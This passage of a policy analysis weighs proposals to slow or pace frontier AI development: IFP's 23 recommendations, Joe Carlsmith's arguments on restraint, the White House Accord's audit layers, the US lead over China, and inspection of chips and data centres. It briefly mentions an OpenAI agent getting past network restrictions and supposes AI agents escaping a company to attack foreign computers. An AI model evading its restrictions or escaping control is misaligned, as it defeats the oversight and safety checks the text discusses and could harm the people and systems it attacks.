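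There is much less evidence that this automation will make capabilities improve faster. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent data showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Research might also run short of data, or AI might improve mainly at problems whose answers a computer can check. IFP considers the possible dangers serious but hard to evaluate, and notes that slowing down could delay new medicines and economic growth.

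IFP also objects that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or useful products. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. This proposal should appeal to people who disagree about the future, since those who expect no sudden acceleration would also expect the limits never to apply. They would still have to agree on the thresholds, which is difficult when even the best tests are running out of hard tasks.

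In the meantime, IFP makes 23 recommendations intended to be useful even if the feared acceleration never happens.

| Area | Number | What IFP recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies share data on research automation, and Congress requires incident reports, whistleblower protection and disclosure of risk management |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, clearer roles for agencies and better intelligence on foreign AI |
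| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for rapid improvements in capability |
| Verification | 6 | A consortium with industry, hardware test sites, prizes, a fully verifiable data centre, government research and intelligence monitoring of computing power |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyber and biological attacks |
| American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, tracking of chip sales, action against distillation, secure weights, more electricity and easier construction of data centres |
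| International cooperation | 2 | Guidelines and verification work with China, and joint work among countries with national AI institutes |

None of these measures would slow American developers now, and some would help them build faster. But the government could not run the AI Futures Project's risk cap without many of them. The recommended budget for CAISI, for instance, is more than eight times what the centre currently gets. IFP also warns that if the government does not prepare, a frightening incident could lead to a blunt response such as a ban on new data centres.

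Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, because they show that companies sometimes stop when they find a problem. But a delay to one model does not show what a company would do if waiting meant losing its place at the frontier.

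President Trump rejected a slowdown more firmly. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His warning is a good reason to be suspicious of rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but it applies less to limits based on computing power or capability, which would bind those companies first.

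### Objections from a supporter of restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to restrain AI development when safety requires it. He also thinks some ways of doing so could leave the world worse off.

Carlsmith argues, against a common objection, that competing countries may not always race, even without an enforceable agreement. In his example, there is a 50% chance of human extinction if a country builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%.

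Suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, and a world its rival leads at 0.2. It values a world in which neither rushed at 0.6, halfway between the last two. If the rival is rushing, the country gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by getting there first and only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 by holding back, so it should rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 from getting there first.

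Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do, like the two firms facing a middling risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Restraint is the best reply to restraint unless the country values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11.

The example requires both governments to believe in the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence carries almost no risk of extinction will race regardless of what the rival does. Trump's statements suggest that governments may have to be persuaded of the danger before they can reach any bargain.

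Carlsmith accepts Bostrom's point that more people die if AI is delayed. But he argues that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by enough. Assuming a yearly death rate of 0.75% and a 0.1% yearly risk that something else destroys civilisation, the reduction needed is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which losses count. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the danger by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. For the same reason, he criticises campaigners who would demand near-proof of safety before development resumed.

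He worries most that restraint would concentrate power. A domestic regulator need not create this problem, because it can approve AI systems without building any, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft they don't build. An international system has no neutral government to do this. Countries might combine their work in one huge project, or one country might use military superiority to hold back the rest. A company or government racing to develop AI could also gain too much power, so this objection counts against particular forms of restraint more than against slowing down in general.

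Carlsmith would also rather check safety at each new level of capability, and let developers continue when they pass, than impose one long pause. Regulators would need to be able to approve safe work as well as stop dangerous work, and useful safety research would have to continue in the meantime, or a pause might only postpone the same danger.

### What the White House Accord checks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the United States has to a common standard for frontier development. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September. It is voluntary, and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

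The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls track whether models behave as intended in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during training and after release. An internal team tests those controls and fixes problems, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results and enforces fixes.

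On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for some of this work, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same day.

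The Accord covers training, so it addresses dangers that release rules miss. For example, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's network restrictions before an agent got past them. But the audit checks whether a company's controls work, and none of the commitments that Baker Botts lists limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one.

The Accord could slow a company indirectly if its board refused to let training continue until staff had fixed a problem. It is uncertain whether a board would do that during a race, because it answers to the company's owners. The company also hires the auditor, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checks from people the company does not pay. Publishing the audit results would help the public judge these checks, as would stating what an auditor can do if a company ignores a warning.

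The same auditors could later help enforce a real limit, such as the AI Futures Project's risk cap, which needs people who know how the companies work. The auditors would already have that knowledge, but they would also need a standard for unacceptable danger and the legal power to stop work that exceeded it.

### How much of the lead over China could a pause use?

Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down. Carlsmith also takes this concern seriously, because an authoritarian government that gained a lasting lead in AI might use it to dominate other countries permanently. If a country slows down alone and wants to stay ahead, it can delay only by less than its current lead. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, within about seven months of the frontier.

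The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and pause for three. If Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the lead would fall to three months. If half of their progress depended on new American work, they would advance by only a month and a half, and the lead would fall to four and a half months.

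Nobody knows the real proportion, and Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models for some time. But a two-week pause, like OpenAI's in August, would use up little of the lead either way. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a year-long slowdown. The AI Futures Project would therefore adjust American limits to Chinese behaviour, tightening them if China adopted similar rules and relaxing them if it sped up.

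IFP wants the United States to lengthen its lead over China first, partly through chip export controls, to gain more time and leverage. The same measures could make Chinese officials doubt that a later offer to slow down together was sincere. A government pursuing both a longer lead and a joint slowdown would need to explain what China could gain by cooperating.

### What inspectors would need to see

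In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. An AI agreement would likewise start with things inspectors can find and count, such as advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers, and large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and equipment. Inspectors could record where the chips are and check whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Carlsmith points to proposals for chips that report their location or measure how much computing they do. IFP's verifiable data centre would let engineers test such methods before a treaty depended on them.

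Better algorithms are much harder to observe, because researchers can develop them in an ordinary office. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developer paused completely, a secret project with much less computing power could eventually catch up. The table shows how long that would take.

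| Secret project's computing power | If the requirement halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% of the leader's | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

During a pause, progress might be slower than this because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research. An agreement could compensate for this progress by lowering its computing limits every year. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. After that, countries might need to watch individual researchers, and he fears that this surveillance would itself be dangerous.

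Approving new work would be even harder. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to explain its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, who could pass them to Chinese developers. China would have the same worry about American staff. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage. They could also ban all further development, but that would also stop companies that had a good safety case. Carlsmith hopes that AI tools might one day check sensitive evidence without revealing it, though he does not claim to have a solution.

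Countries in an agreement also need a way to respond if one of them expels inspectors. They could agree to put data centres in places that other countries could attack if cooperation collapsed. The threat of attack might deter cheating, but it would make a false accusation much more dangerous.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started with far smaller steps. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement the next day called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November under the announcements, which Axios and Reuters reported.

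A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even between rivals. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could explain what had happened before China mistook it for a deliberate attack. But sharing such warnings does not require either country to reveal its training plans or slow its training.

IFP would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid improvements in AI and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Amodei thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. Even without an agreement, engineers from both countries could begin testing inspection methods on older chips and models that neither side needs to keep secret.
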